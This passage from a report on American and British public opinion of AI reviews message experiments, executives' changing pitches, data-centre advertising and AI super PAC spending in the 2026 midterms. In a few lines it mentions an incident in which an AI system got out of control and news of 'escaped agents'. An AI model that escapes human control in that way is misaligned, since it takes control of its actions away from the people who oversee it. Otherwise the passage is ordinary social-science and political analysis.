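effect = share after the speech − share in the control group = 61.4% − 64.0% = −2.6 points

Chance can also produce small differences, and the size of the groups determines how large these are likely to be. The usual measure is the standard error:

standard error = √(0.64 × 0.36 × (1/2,773 + 1/3,304)) = 0.012, or 1.2 points

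The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the speech could have lowered the share by anything from 0.2 to 5 points. It probably did something, but it may have done almost nothing. The pessimistic speech raised the share by 6.7 points, which is far too much to be luck. (Battiston and colleagues also adjusted for differences in age, education and occupation between the groups, which changes the calculation only slightly.)

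An effect of −2.6 points means about one reader in 40 changed their answer, on balance. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could go on, so they gave it more attention than most people give a political speech.

The question is an imperfect measure of hostility to AI. Someone who likes AI may still want rules for it, and someone who believed the optimistic speech might want politicians to intervene in AI's favour. Some readers apparently wanted this, since support for tax credits for innovation rose by 3.3 points.

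### Articles about benefits and articles about risks

An American experiment published in the journal Science Communication in 2025 measured people's opinions of AI more directly. The participants, surveyed in May 2024, came from an online panel that resembled the population in age, sex, education, region and race but was not a random sample. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Then 829 people read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, 877 read a 405-word one about its risks, and a control group of 1,330 read nothing more.

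The two articles covered the same topics. The first described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition, and teaching that adapts to each student. The second described serious errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, and suggested that students might never learn to write. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, and the table gives the difference from the control group.

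| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

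The benefits article did change people's minds, as the missing-benefits explanation predicts. A rise of 0.24 is what we would see if 24 readers in every 100 had moved up one step and the others had stayed where they were. The risks article had nearly three times as large an effect on support for development. It also lowered readers' trust in science's ability to solve problems, by 0.22, while the benefits article did nothing for it. (The second and third rows are identical to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error.)

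The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The people left in the two article groups were therefore more patient than the control group and may have differed from it in other ways. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same rule applied to both. Support for developing AI was 0.91 points higher after the benefits article than after the risks article.

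Slogan-length messages, which people see far more often than articles, have much less effect. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 58% of people who saw no message supported AI development. The share was 59% among people who read a single sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read one saying that it could disrupt lives and end humanity.

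Both articles mixed several arguments, so the experiment can't show which benefit persuaded people. It would be especially useful to know whether readers cared about what AI could do or about sharing in the gains. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial at Cornell University, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that comes close to testing this. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make workers more productive and better paid, and the third covers an unrelated economic idea. Half the participants would also see a phrase reminding them of advances in AI before they answered.

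The trial was due to run for 11 days in June 2026, but the registry had no results in October. With about 500 people per video, the trial could easily miss a small effect. The groups' answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by about 6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, more than twice the effect of Battiston's optimistic speech.

### Telling people that AI saves energy

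We can learn more from a message about a single benefit, because we can see whether approval of one use of AI spreads to the rest. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a paper for the Institute of Labor Economics, with 2,142 Americans from the opt-in panel Prolific.

Some participants read that AI could cut the energy used in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% when combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. Others read that if Google added AI to every search, it would use as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read neither message. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

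The control group averaged 8.5. People who read the good news averaged about 29 (20.5 points higher), and those who read the bad news averaged about −21 (29.4 points lower). People seem to have had few fixed opinions on the subject, since one paragraph was enough to move them from mildly positive to clearly positive or clearly negative. Both groups of readers also felt less well informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, perhaps because they hadn't realised how much there was to know.

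The good news did not clearly change participants' views of AI in general, as measured by their ratings of its effect on their own lives, their work and humanity. After the bad news, ratings of its effect on humanity fell by 10.5 points. Ratings for their own lives and work fell by nearly 6 points each, but those two results disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues left out the statistical controls. People who read the bad news also said they would use chatbots less, while those who read the good news did not plan to use them more.

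If benefits and harms worked the same way through the affect heuristic, good news about buildings should have made people feel slightly better about AI everywhere. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that the two texts were not matched. The good news was about heating and cooling buildings, while the bad news named ChatGPT and concerned AI as a whole, so its effect was more likely to spread.

The messages about AI's benefits were more effective at promoting products. They moved people's preferences by 11 points towards a thermostat with AI and by 12 points towards a fridge with AI, on 200-point scales. They also raised support for government subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI by 15 points, and made people 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot, even though chatbots have nothing to do with insulation or boilers. These results are somewhat encouraging for a company selling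 AI thermostats, although people who say they prefer a product may not buy it. They are less encouraging for a company that hopes its thermostat will improve AI's reputation.

The good news didn't clearly reduce support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies either, although the estimate was in that direction. The bad news raised support for them by 5.4 points.

### Explaining what AI is

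People might also become less hostile if they understood AI better. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, wanted to help advocates explain bias in AI and build support for regulation, so it tested messages about harm more than benefits. Some results are relevant to both.

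The experiments tested 32 short messages on about 225 people each and compared them with a control group that read nothing. A message about the people who choose the data, test the system and interpret the results made readers about 4% or 6% less likely to think that AI can work without humans, depending on the version. Comparing AI to an echo of society's biases did little to help readers understand that biased AI can cause harm, but agreement rose by 6.5% when the message added that AI echoes the interests of the powerful. The complaint that AI serves powerful people seems to persuade readers more easily than a technical account of bias.

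These effects are less certain than they look. The institute measured at least five kinds of opinion for each message, which makes 160 comparisons. Even if no message had worked, about eight would have passed the usual 5% significance test by chance. The institute also counted some weaker results as support. The dates are puzzling too, since it says the experiments ended in March 2023 but drew on group discussions from August 2023.

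The nearest thing to a benefits message described the AI that people already use without noticing, such as spam filters, fraud alerts and film recommendations. Each version ended with a call to make sure AI isn't used to cause harm, so the message wasn't purely positive. The institute doesn't include it among its recommended messages. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the polls in which Americans became more aware of the AI around them without becoming less concerned.

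Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute told people in interviews and focus groups that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and is not aware or conscious. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The explanation seemed to reassure them, according to the institute. They began to talk about AI as something that people control.

That conversation had no control group, and someone who has just heard an expert-sounding definition may not want to argue with it. The reassurance is also a bad reason to stop worrying, because an AI system could hack a power station without being conscious, and Evan Hubinger's warning doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings. If the definition does reassure people, that is partly because it is about consciousness rather than the dangers that worry the experts.

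### Large promises and smaller ones

Companies usually test messages before paying to broadcast them, often with focus groups or dial tests. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear in a script. Researchers can see which sentence people disliked and ask them why, which a survey experiment rarely reveals. But without a control group, they can't tell whether the script changed anyone's opinion, and a few dozen people are too few to measure how common a reaction is.

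Surveying the same people before and after a message can still give misleading results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard University about the danger AI could pose to humanity's survival. The audience's median estimate of that danger, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Little else can have happened to them during the event, so the talk probably caused much of the rise. But they had chosen to attend, and some may have wanted to agree with the speaker. Their median estimate was also already 50% before the talk, so they weren't much like the general public.

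Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants heard a script in favour of safety rules and a "techno-optimistic" script against them. They didn't believe many of the optimistic script's claims about health, long life, food production and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use, and didn't accept that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

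Engagious, a research firm, was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules and calls the optimistic script the opposition's, so someone paid to write the best case for AI might have done better. The list of rejected claims is still useful because AI companies make similar promises. Dario Amodei's belief that curing cancer would improve AI's reputation is compatible with people rejecting these claims, since he is talking about an actual cure rather than a promise of one.

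Large warnings had the same problem as large promises. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident that summer in which an AI system got out of control. Participants who might have dismissed the danger as scaremongering now found it plausible, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident before.

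Engagious concludes that people need a real example before they will take catastrophic risks seriously. That is a reasonable guess, but the firm made other changes to its script when it added the example. In the new version, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't convinced people who used AI and felt no dumber, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. To find out how much the example mattered, Engagious would have to randomly assign people to get the same script with or without it.

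Surveys of reactions to quotations also suggest that people respond better to smaller promises. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, showed American voters statements about AI without saying who had made them. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws.

| Speaker, hidden from respondents | Claim | Agree | Disagree |
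|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing our civilisation has made, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | The US must cut red tape and build AI infrastructure to win | 35% | 21% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Faster scientific progress and productivity from AI will greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |

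Voters agreed with Altman about as often as with Andreessen, but far fewer disagreed with Altman. Toscano and Stone take this to mean that Americans like AI more as a tool for science than as a moral cause. But Altman's statement was ambitious too, since he said the future could be "vastly better than the present". Andreessen also told readers that AI is not a risk they should fear, which gives anyone worried about AI a reason to disagree.

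The most popular statement came from Pope Leo XIV, who said that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment". Sixty per cent agreed, but the statement is so hard to disagree with that this reveals little about what people think of AI. The 44% who agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man are more informative, because many people could have disagreed with it.

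People can also agree with a message on its own but choose a competing concern over it. The claim that America must beat China is a benefits message too, although the benefit goes to the country. For *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. A majority chose stricter rules, even if China might then overtake the United States. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A majority gave a similar answer in March 2025, when most voters also said they wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

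Most voters therefore seem to want to win the AI race with China, but they don't accept that as a reason to go without rules, so politicians who use this argument may persuade few of them. However, Change Research didn't randomly vary the argument, so its polls can't show whether hearing it changes anyone's mind.

### Who is speaking

People might reject a promise because it sounds implausible or because of who is making it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* comes closest to measuring this. The firm advises Democrats on which messages win votes. In March 2026 it asked 2,716 people how much they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will create economic productivity "that benefits everyone". Thirty-six per cent trusted the statement and 56% distrusted it. For the promise that AI would not cause widespread job losses,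 26% trusted it and 67% didn't.

About as many people agreed with Altman's anonymous statement (38%) as trusted the leaders' promise (36%), but three times as many distrusted the leaders as disagreed with Altman. Some of the extra distrust may come from naming the leaders, as the distrust explanation would predict. The leaders' promise of AI that "benefits everyone" is also a claim about sharing, and more Americans doubt that AI's gains will be shared than doubt that they exist. Blue Rose Research also gave people less room to be undecided. Only 8% of its respondents were not sure, while 44% of Toscano and Stone's voters neither agreed nor disagreed with Altman.

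Brodeur and colleagues randomly attributed each text to either a scientific source or a news article, and the source made almost no difference. Positive texts raised the rating of AI's effect on the environment by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientific source and 20.7 points when attributed to a news article. Neither source sells AI, however, so the result doesn't show whether an AI company would do as well speaking for itself. Testing that would require giving people the same promise from the company and from an independent doctor or scientist.

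Engagious' first round of focus groups suggests that the heads of AI companies fail to convince many conservatives even when they criticise their own technology. This counts against the idea that people readily believe a company's warnings because it has no reason to invent them. But most people in the Politico poll did not think the September warnings were a marketing stunt, so suspicion may have eased since the summer, or the focus groups may have been unusual.

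### Populist messages and the argument over Blue Rose Research

Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters in January 2026, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Videos about AI still seem to persuade people. The firm combined experiments on more than a thousand social media videos, made between January 2025 and March 2026, and measured how much each one raised support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI raised it more than videos on other topics did.

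Its example script says that corporations will use AI to fire everyone and keep the profits. It then promises a guaranteed job for anyone AI replaces, free family health care and protection from losing their home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. A voter could like these policies without having any opinion about AI. The firm measured support for Democrats, so its results don't show whether the videos made people more hostile to AI.

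They do suggest that a message about who gains from AI can persuade people, as FrameWorks Institute's message about power did. Battiston's results are less encouraging for anyone who wants to build a movement on such a message, because the pessimistic speech made readers more likely to want politicians to intervene but no more likely to say they would sign a petition.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the Blue Rose report a campaign document for the Democratic Party. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster technological growth, makes several accusations, some stronger than others.

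ITIF is right about the wording of the questions. In one, people chose between helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and helping American companies compete, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". People preferred the first option by 58% to 20%. Few people will choose an option that includes eliminating jobs, so the result compares a Democratic slogan with an unflattering version of the Republican one, and doesn't show what people would want from a detailed policy.

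ITIF is also right about the example script, which says that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. No mainstream forecast comes near that figure. Scaring people with a false number may well win votes, but an honest version of the video might do worse, and Blue Rose Research gives no sign of having tested one. The report also gives little evidence for its claim that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat", because none of the questions it shows asks whether they connect the two.

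ITIF's accusation that the firm primed respondents is weaker. It says the surveys introduced the idea of a "rigged" economy before asking for people's views. But the sentence it objects to is commentary in the report, and nothing suggests respondents saw it. In December 2025 the firm asked whether the economy is rigged, and in March 2026 it asked about workers and profits in a separate survey.

ITIF also complains that the report hides its most balanced result, that 44% are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. That result is on the same slide as the alarming one that ITIF contrasts it with, under a heading which says that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF leaves out a third result on the slide, that 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% pessimistic. The Annenberg survey, which used a random sample, found the same shares expecting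 a positive and a negative effect on the country, so if one of Blue Rose's figures represents public opinion, it is more likely to be this one.

The video tests still have some value despite their partisan purpose, because a firm that wants to win elections has good reason to find out which videos work. But it has less reason to publish results for videos that failed, and it doesn't give the size of the effects in figures, so outsiders can't check how much better the AI videos did. ITIF's criticisms don't apply to the question about trust, which offered no loaded alternative. A majority of people who answered it distrusted the promise that AI will benefit everyone.

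### Counter-messages

People who read about AI's benefits in an experiment don't usually hear from anyone who disagrees. Outside experiments, an advertisement for AI competes with news about layoffs, electricity bills and escaped agents. Battiston's balanced speech included both hopes and fears, so it gives some idea of what happens when people hear both sides.

| Difference from the control group, in points | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
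|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Give a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | Not reported |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

The balanced speech raised the demand for intervention by more than half as much as the pessimistic speech did, so the two sides did not cancel out. The fears had more influence than the hopes, as they did when people read about only one of them. A company that answers every warning with an equally good promise should therefore expect public opinion to move against it.

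The optimistic speech's effect on the demand for intervention came entirely from readers who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. This counts against the idea that good news only persuades people who already like AI. The speech also made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, but no more willing to sign the optimistic one. They became less opposed to AI without becoming its supporters, like the shoppers who bought GM tomato purée but didn't defend it. Of the people who signed a real petition on Change.org, 52% chose the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

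### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions a few minutes after the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no difference between people who had read the optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech and people who had read none. The speeches' effects on demand for intervention and on preferences for particular policies seem to have disappeared.

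The follow-up survey was too small to give much evidence on whether the effect of the optimistic speech lasted. With roughly 750 people in each group, a difference of less than about 5 points could be due to chance, so the original 2.6-point difference could have lasted in full without being detected. The pessimistic speech's 6.7-point difference would probably have shown up if it had lasted. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also came between the two surveys, and may have made people forget a speech by an imaginary politician.

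If the effect of a single message fades within two months, any lasting effect depends on repetition. People who see an advertisement for AI every week might keep the small gain or stop paying attention, and a one-off experiment can't show which. A year of alarming articles might also have a large effect even if a single one may have little lasting effect, but none of these studies followed people who read about AI for that long.

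Opinion may also have become harder to change since these experiments, because people who have heard many arguments about AI have less to learn from another. The Science Communication experiment dates from May 2024 and Battiston's from that autumn, before most of the news about escaped agents, cancelled data centres and AI companies' requests for a slowdown. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment dates from 2025.

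Using AI may change attitudes more than reading about it. In Haslberger and colleagues' British experiment, trying ChatGPT reduced support for government limits on AI by at least 7 points, compared with 2.6 points for Battiston's optimistic speech. The countries and questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Someone who finishes a report in half the time with AI can see the benefit without relying on a company's claims. However, the effect of using AI may also fade.

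## How companies, governments and campaigns have presented AI, and what followed

Executives, ministers and campaigners present AI to everyone at once. Unlike in an experiment, researchers can't separate people who saw a message from people who didn't, so nobody can say what the public would have thought without these messages. The record is still useful because people with a lot of money at stake had to decide what to say about AI, and several of them changed their approach during 2026.

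### "Get on the AI train"

Until early 2026, AI companies often told the public that AI was coming whether people liked it or not. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* sums up their message as "Get on the AI train or get left behind." Executives also predicted many job losses, as Dario Amodei did in 2025, and some warned of extinction. The New Republic's April 2026 essay *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* complains that Sam Altman and Amodei swung for years between two bad futures, one in which AI exterminates humanity and another in which it takes people's jobs or pushes them into gig work.

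A Financial Times column (also published in The Irish Times as *AI has an awful image problem*) describes executives' messages about AI as mixed. They warned of job losses and existential risk, but also promised to cure disease and tackle climate change. This mixture probably helped them less than they hoped. When Battiston and colleagues gave people a speech that combined hopes and fears about AI, the fears had more influence.

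The threat of being left behind may still be effective in getting people to use AI. Axios describes a 20-year-old student in North Carolina who feels she has to learn AI to stay competitive in the job market, even if this conflicts with her ethics. If many other users feel as she does, the message would increase use without increasing approval, which is the pattern in American polls, but nobody has measured how many do.

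### How the executives changed their message

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, was among the first to argue that the AI industry had to earn public acceptance. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he warned that the industry would lose public permission to use scarce energy unless AI improved areas such as health and education. His argument resembles Brian Chesky's about useful products, but Nadella's examples were public services, and he tied them to the burden that AI's energy use places on the public.

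Altman changed his message several times. In March he acknowledged the public's scepticism at an infrastructure summit and said that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital, according to Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026). By June he was trying to sound more reassuring. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan that rejected full automation as a goal, as TechRadar reported in *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*.

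In that plan, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where electric light extended people's days and pumps and refrigerators spared them hard work. They conceded that many of the benefits arrived unevenly. The history supports their case less than it appears to, because private utilities left most American farms without power until the federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives in the 1930s. Farmers already understood the value of electric light but needed somebody to pay for the lines.

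In August Altman blamed the industry itself, saying on a podcast that its leaders had not done a very good job of explaining AI's benefits, though he also called people's scepticism of rapid change "probably a good feature of human society" (Washington Examiner, *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*, 2026). Days later he made his most quoted remark, "Clearly, people hate data centers" (Osmonbekov, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, 2026). In July he had compared data centres to nuclear plants, saying he would not much like to live beside one even though he knew it was safe (凤凰网, *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼承认民众讨厌数据中心*, 2026). More of Gallup's respondents opposed a local data centre than a local nuclear plant.

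On 3 September Altman told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of communicating AI's benefits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*. He wanted the industry to talk more about creativity and entrepreneurship. A few days later he tried this himself in the Axios interview *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026). He said he used to find people with a business idea and no technical skill ridiculous, but that AI now lets them build what they imagine.

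This message suits the people who already gain most from AI. In Anthropic's interviews, self-employed people were far more likely than employees to describe an economic gain from it. An employee who doesn't want to start a company may hear "the revenge of the ideas person" as one more thing to keep up with.

By November, Altman was talking about control, a different diagnosis from the one he gave in September. At a conference in California on 16 November, he said that promising people cures for cancer and cheaper products in return for losing all say over their future was "a terrible sales pitch", as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI boss Altman acknowledges public anger over data centres*. Someone who believes in the cure can still refuse that bargain, so explaining the benefits more clearly would not win them over.

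Amodei changed his message less. In the spring he repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model that it would give only to a few partners. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. The criticism was weak because Altman had issued warnings about AI himself, and in September he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei did say more about who will gain. He told the Financial Times columnist that growth had been hard to achieve in recent decades and redistribution relatively easy, but that AI might reverse this.

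None of these changes visibly affected opinion. Quinnipiac's figures on harm in daily life barely moved between March and September. But this is a weak test of the new messages, because few Americans will have heard what Altman said on a podcast or at a conference.

### Paid advertising

Advertising reaches many more people. Build American AI, a nonprofit group that does not have to name its donors, has said it holds $50 million in cash. It is spending tens of millions of dollars to improve opinion of data centres, according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026). One of its social media posts began "Data centers are not evil" and then called them providers of jobs and services. Ecarma's newsletter is hostile to the group, but the post can be judged on its own wording. Its opening is defensive, and it leaves out who would get the jobs and how many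 there would be.

Spending on such advertising grew before the midterm elections of November 2026. At the end of August, an AI advocacy group began campaigning for data centres in battleground states (Curi, 2026, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*). *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) described leading technology executives paying for advertisements to change the public's mind. A week earlier, in *Panicking Tech Execs Try to Pivot Message on AI Data Centers* (2026), Wilkins had dismissed their new messages as "smoke-and-mirrors".

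No group seems to have published a measurement of what its advertisements achieved. They could have tested this fairly cheaply by advertising in some randomly chosen counties and not in others, then polling both. Perhaps they did and didn't publish the results.

### The Republican memo and the Ohio Senate race

In August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, warned the leading AI companies in a private memo that Senator Jon Husted could lose his Ohio seat because of hostility to data centres. His Democratic opponent, the former senator Sherrod Brown, had spent millions of dollars on advertisements calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Isenstadt (2026), in *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*, reports that the committee told the companies to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should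 want one".

The committee called this a problem of perception, but two of its three questions are about how the gains and costs are divided. Explaining who pays will reassure people only if they aren't the ones paying. Some Ohio Republicans had evidently noticed this. ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) reports that Governor Mike DeWine paused new tax exemptions for data centres in May, and that Husted proposed a law to make states set standards so that data centres would pay for their own power.

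On the day the memo became public, President Trump explained why he thought a community should want a data centre. He said that data centres needed "a little public relations help", that the jobs and taxes were "enormous", and that towns which refused would be left behind (quoted by ABC News). This repeated the industry's old message, but to towns instead of workers. Residents can easily check the claim about jobs, as the Lordstown council had shown.

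Brown won, and if the committee was right, Ohio is the clearest case so far of hostility to AI's infrastructure deciding an important election. But the committee had a reason to blame the AI companies, because a party that is about to lose would rather blame someone else. It also described the race as a "dead heat" when a Fox News poll had Brown 8 points ahead. Brown was well known in Ohio, where he had held a Senate seat until 2025, and he won in a year when Republicans did badly in other close races. The result also can't show that advertising for AI failed, because the cryptocurrency industry spent the most against Brown. It put $64 million into the race, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

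### What the industry's election money bought

AI companies and their investors mostly paid for election advertising through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. These committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants one set of light national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in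 February. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections.

The rivals agree on more than their fight suggests. According to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website, both support some guardrails, including protections for children online, and they differ most over whether federal law should override state law.

| Contest | Spending by AI super PACs | Result |
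|---|---|---|
| Texas, Republican House primary, March | About $372,000 for Chris Gober from a Leading the Future group | Gober won the nomination |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic House primary, June | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores from Leading the Future, about $15 million for him from Public First | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| South Carolina, Senate election, November | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from two groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" |

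Gober's victory is poor evidence that voters liked the industry's message, because his advertisement did not present it. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement introduced him as a "Trump conservative" and came closest to mentioning AI when it cited his support for investing in technology to "defeat China". Whoever wrote it apparently thought that other messages would appeal more to voters.

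The New York result was no great success for Leading the Future either. It helped to defeat Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, but the winner had also run on AI safety. The two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, and Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of this, or 42%, went on supporting or opposing Bores.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. The committees may also have been copying the cryptocurrency industry, which gives money to likely winners to reward loyalty and boast of a high success rate. According to White, the crypto industry's main super PAC backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

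In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including candidates backed by Public First, which favours stricter rules, so party probably explains the defeats better than AI does. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, but most of that money was for cryptocurrency.

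Even so, Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reports. One reason may be that few people choose candidates based on AI. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) in June that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters.

Votes on data centres are better evidence, because the subject was on the ballot. On the same day as the midterms, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. A measure needs only a majority to pass, so if about 70% of people in every community oppose a data centre, as national polls suggest, nearly every measure will pass. The result therefore confirms the polls but doesn't show that opposition had grown. It also shows that people act on their poll answers when they have the chance, whereas in New Zealand questionnaire answers didn't match fruit sales.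 But the fruit buyers saved money by choosing GM, and someone who votes against a data centre gives up very little.

### Offers to towns near data centres

Technology companies have also offered job guarantees, investment in clean water and other local benefits to get data centres approved, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. In one Louisiana parish, where Meta is building a data centre, teachers received bonuses of $50,000. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on the midterms would have paid for 1,580 such bonuses.

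Microsoft made a more general offer in January, promising to subsidise electricity rates and limit water use wherever it builds data centres. Other companies are offering to cover rises in electricity rates or the cost of new infrastructure, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. OpenAI has offered eligible students in Ohio, Georgia and Michigan free use of Codex, its coding agent, according to 凤凰网. Students who want to program may value this, but it doesn't help retired residents who are worried about their water bills.

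Nobody has published a comparison of how often communities accept data centres with and without such offers. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies probably offer most where they expect the strongest resistance. Overall, cancellations have risen over the past year, and the technology analyst Dan Ives, who is known for his optimism about the sector, now expects 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned data centres never to go ahead (Kitson).

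Local offers also do not cover costs that fall elsewhere. Platformer reports that demand from AI has caused a shortage of computer memory, which has helped to push up the average price of computer software and accessories by 15%. Someone who pays more for a laptop in a state with no new data centres gets no teacher bonuses or water pipes in return. In Europe, public opinion may not be the main obstacle. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits*, argues that the limit there is the electricity grid. In Denmark, developers are waiting to connect projects that would need about 60 gigawatts, while the country's demand peaks at 7 gigawatts.

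### Britain's message about benefits

The British government centred its message on everyday benefits when it published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, talked about AI reducing teachers' paperwork, speeding up planning decisions and spotting potholes. The government also cited an estimate, based on work by the International Monetary Fund, that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the economy.

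These promises are more modest than a cure for cancer and easier to check, since people can see whether a pothole has been fixed. They also concern public services, so people can benefit without owning shares in an AI company or running a business. Evidence from message tests supports this approach.

Britain also has a baseline for measuring the plan's results. The government has run a regular survey, *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, since 2021, and job losses were already among the public's main worries about AI before the plan came out. A later fall in worry would not prove that the plan had worked, because Britons also tried new chatbots and read the news in the meantime. But in the 2026 survey *Large Language Models in the UK*, large majorities were still worried about the risks of chatbots, and large majorities were enthusiastic about the benefits. So most Britons probably do not need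 persuading that AI has benefits.

### Four ways to respond to hostility

Executives and politicians have tried four kinds of response, often without distinguishing between them.

| Response | Explanation of hostility it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the benefits better | Missing benefits, where the benefits exist but people haven't seen them | Build American AI's posts |
| Build products people want | Missing benefits, where the products don't exist yet | The affordable on-demand doctor that Chesky hopes for |
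| Share the gains | Expected harms, and the complaint that the benefits go to others | Teacher bonuses in Louisiana |
| Offer rules and a choice | Distrust, and fear of catastrophe | Local votes on data centres |

Better descriptions of AI's benefits have the most direct evidence, but the message tests found mostly small effects, which may not last. Many young adults will probably also discount what they hear if the best-known people in the industry describe the benefits. Сизов cites a CNBC poll that gave people aged 18 to 34 the names of nine leading figures in AI, and most respondents didn't trust them to act responsibly.

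The main evidence for building better products is the British experiment with ChatGPT. A useful product also avoids some of the distrust, because users can judge it for themselves. But American opinion has not visibly softened as chatbot use has risen, so better products may make business sense but do little for public opinion, at least within a few years.

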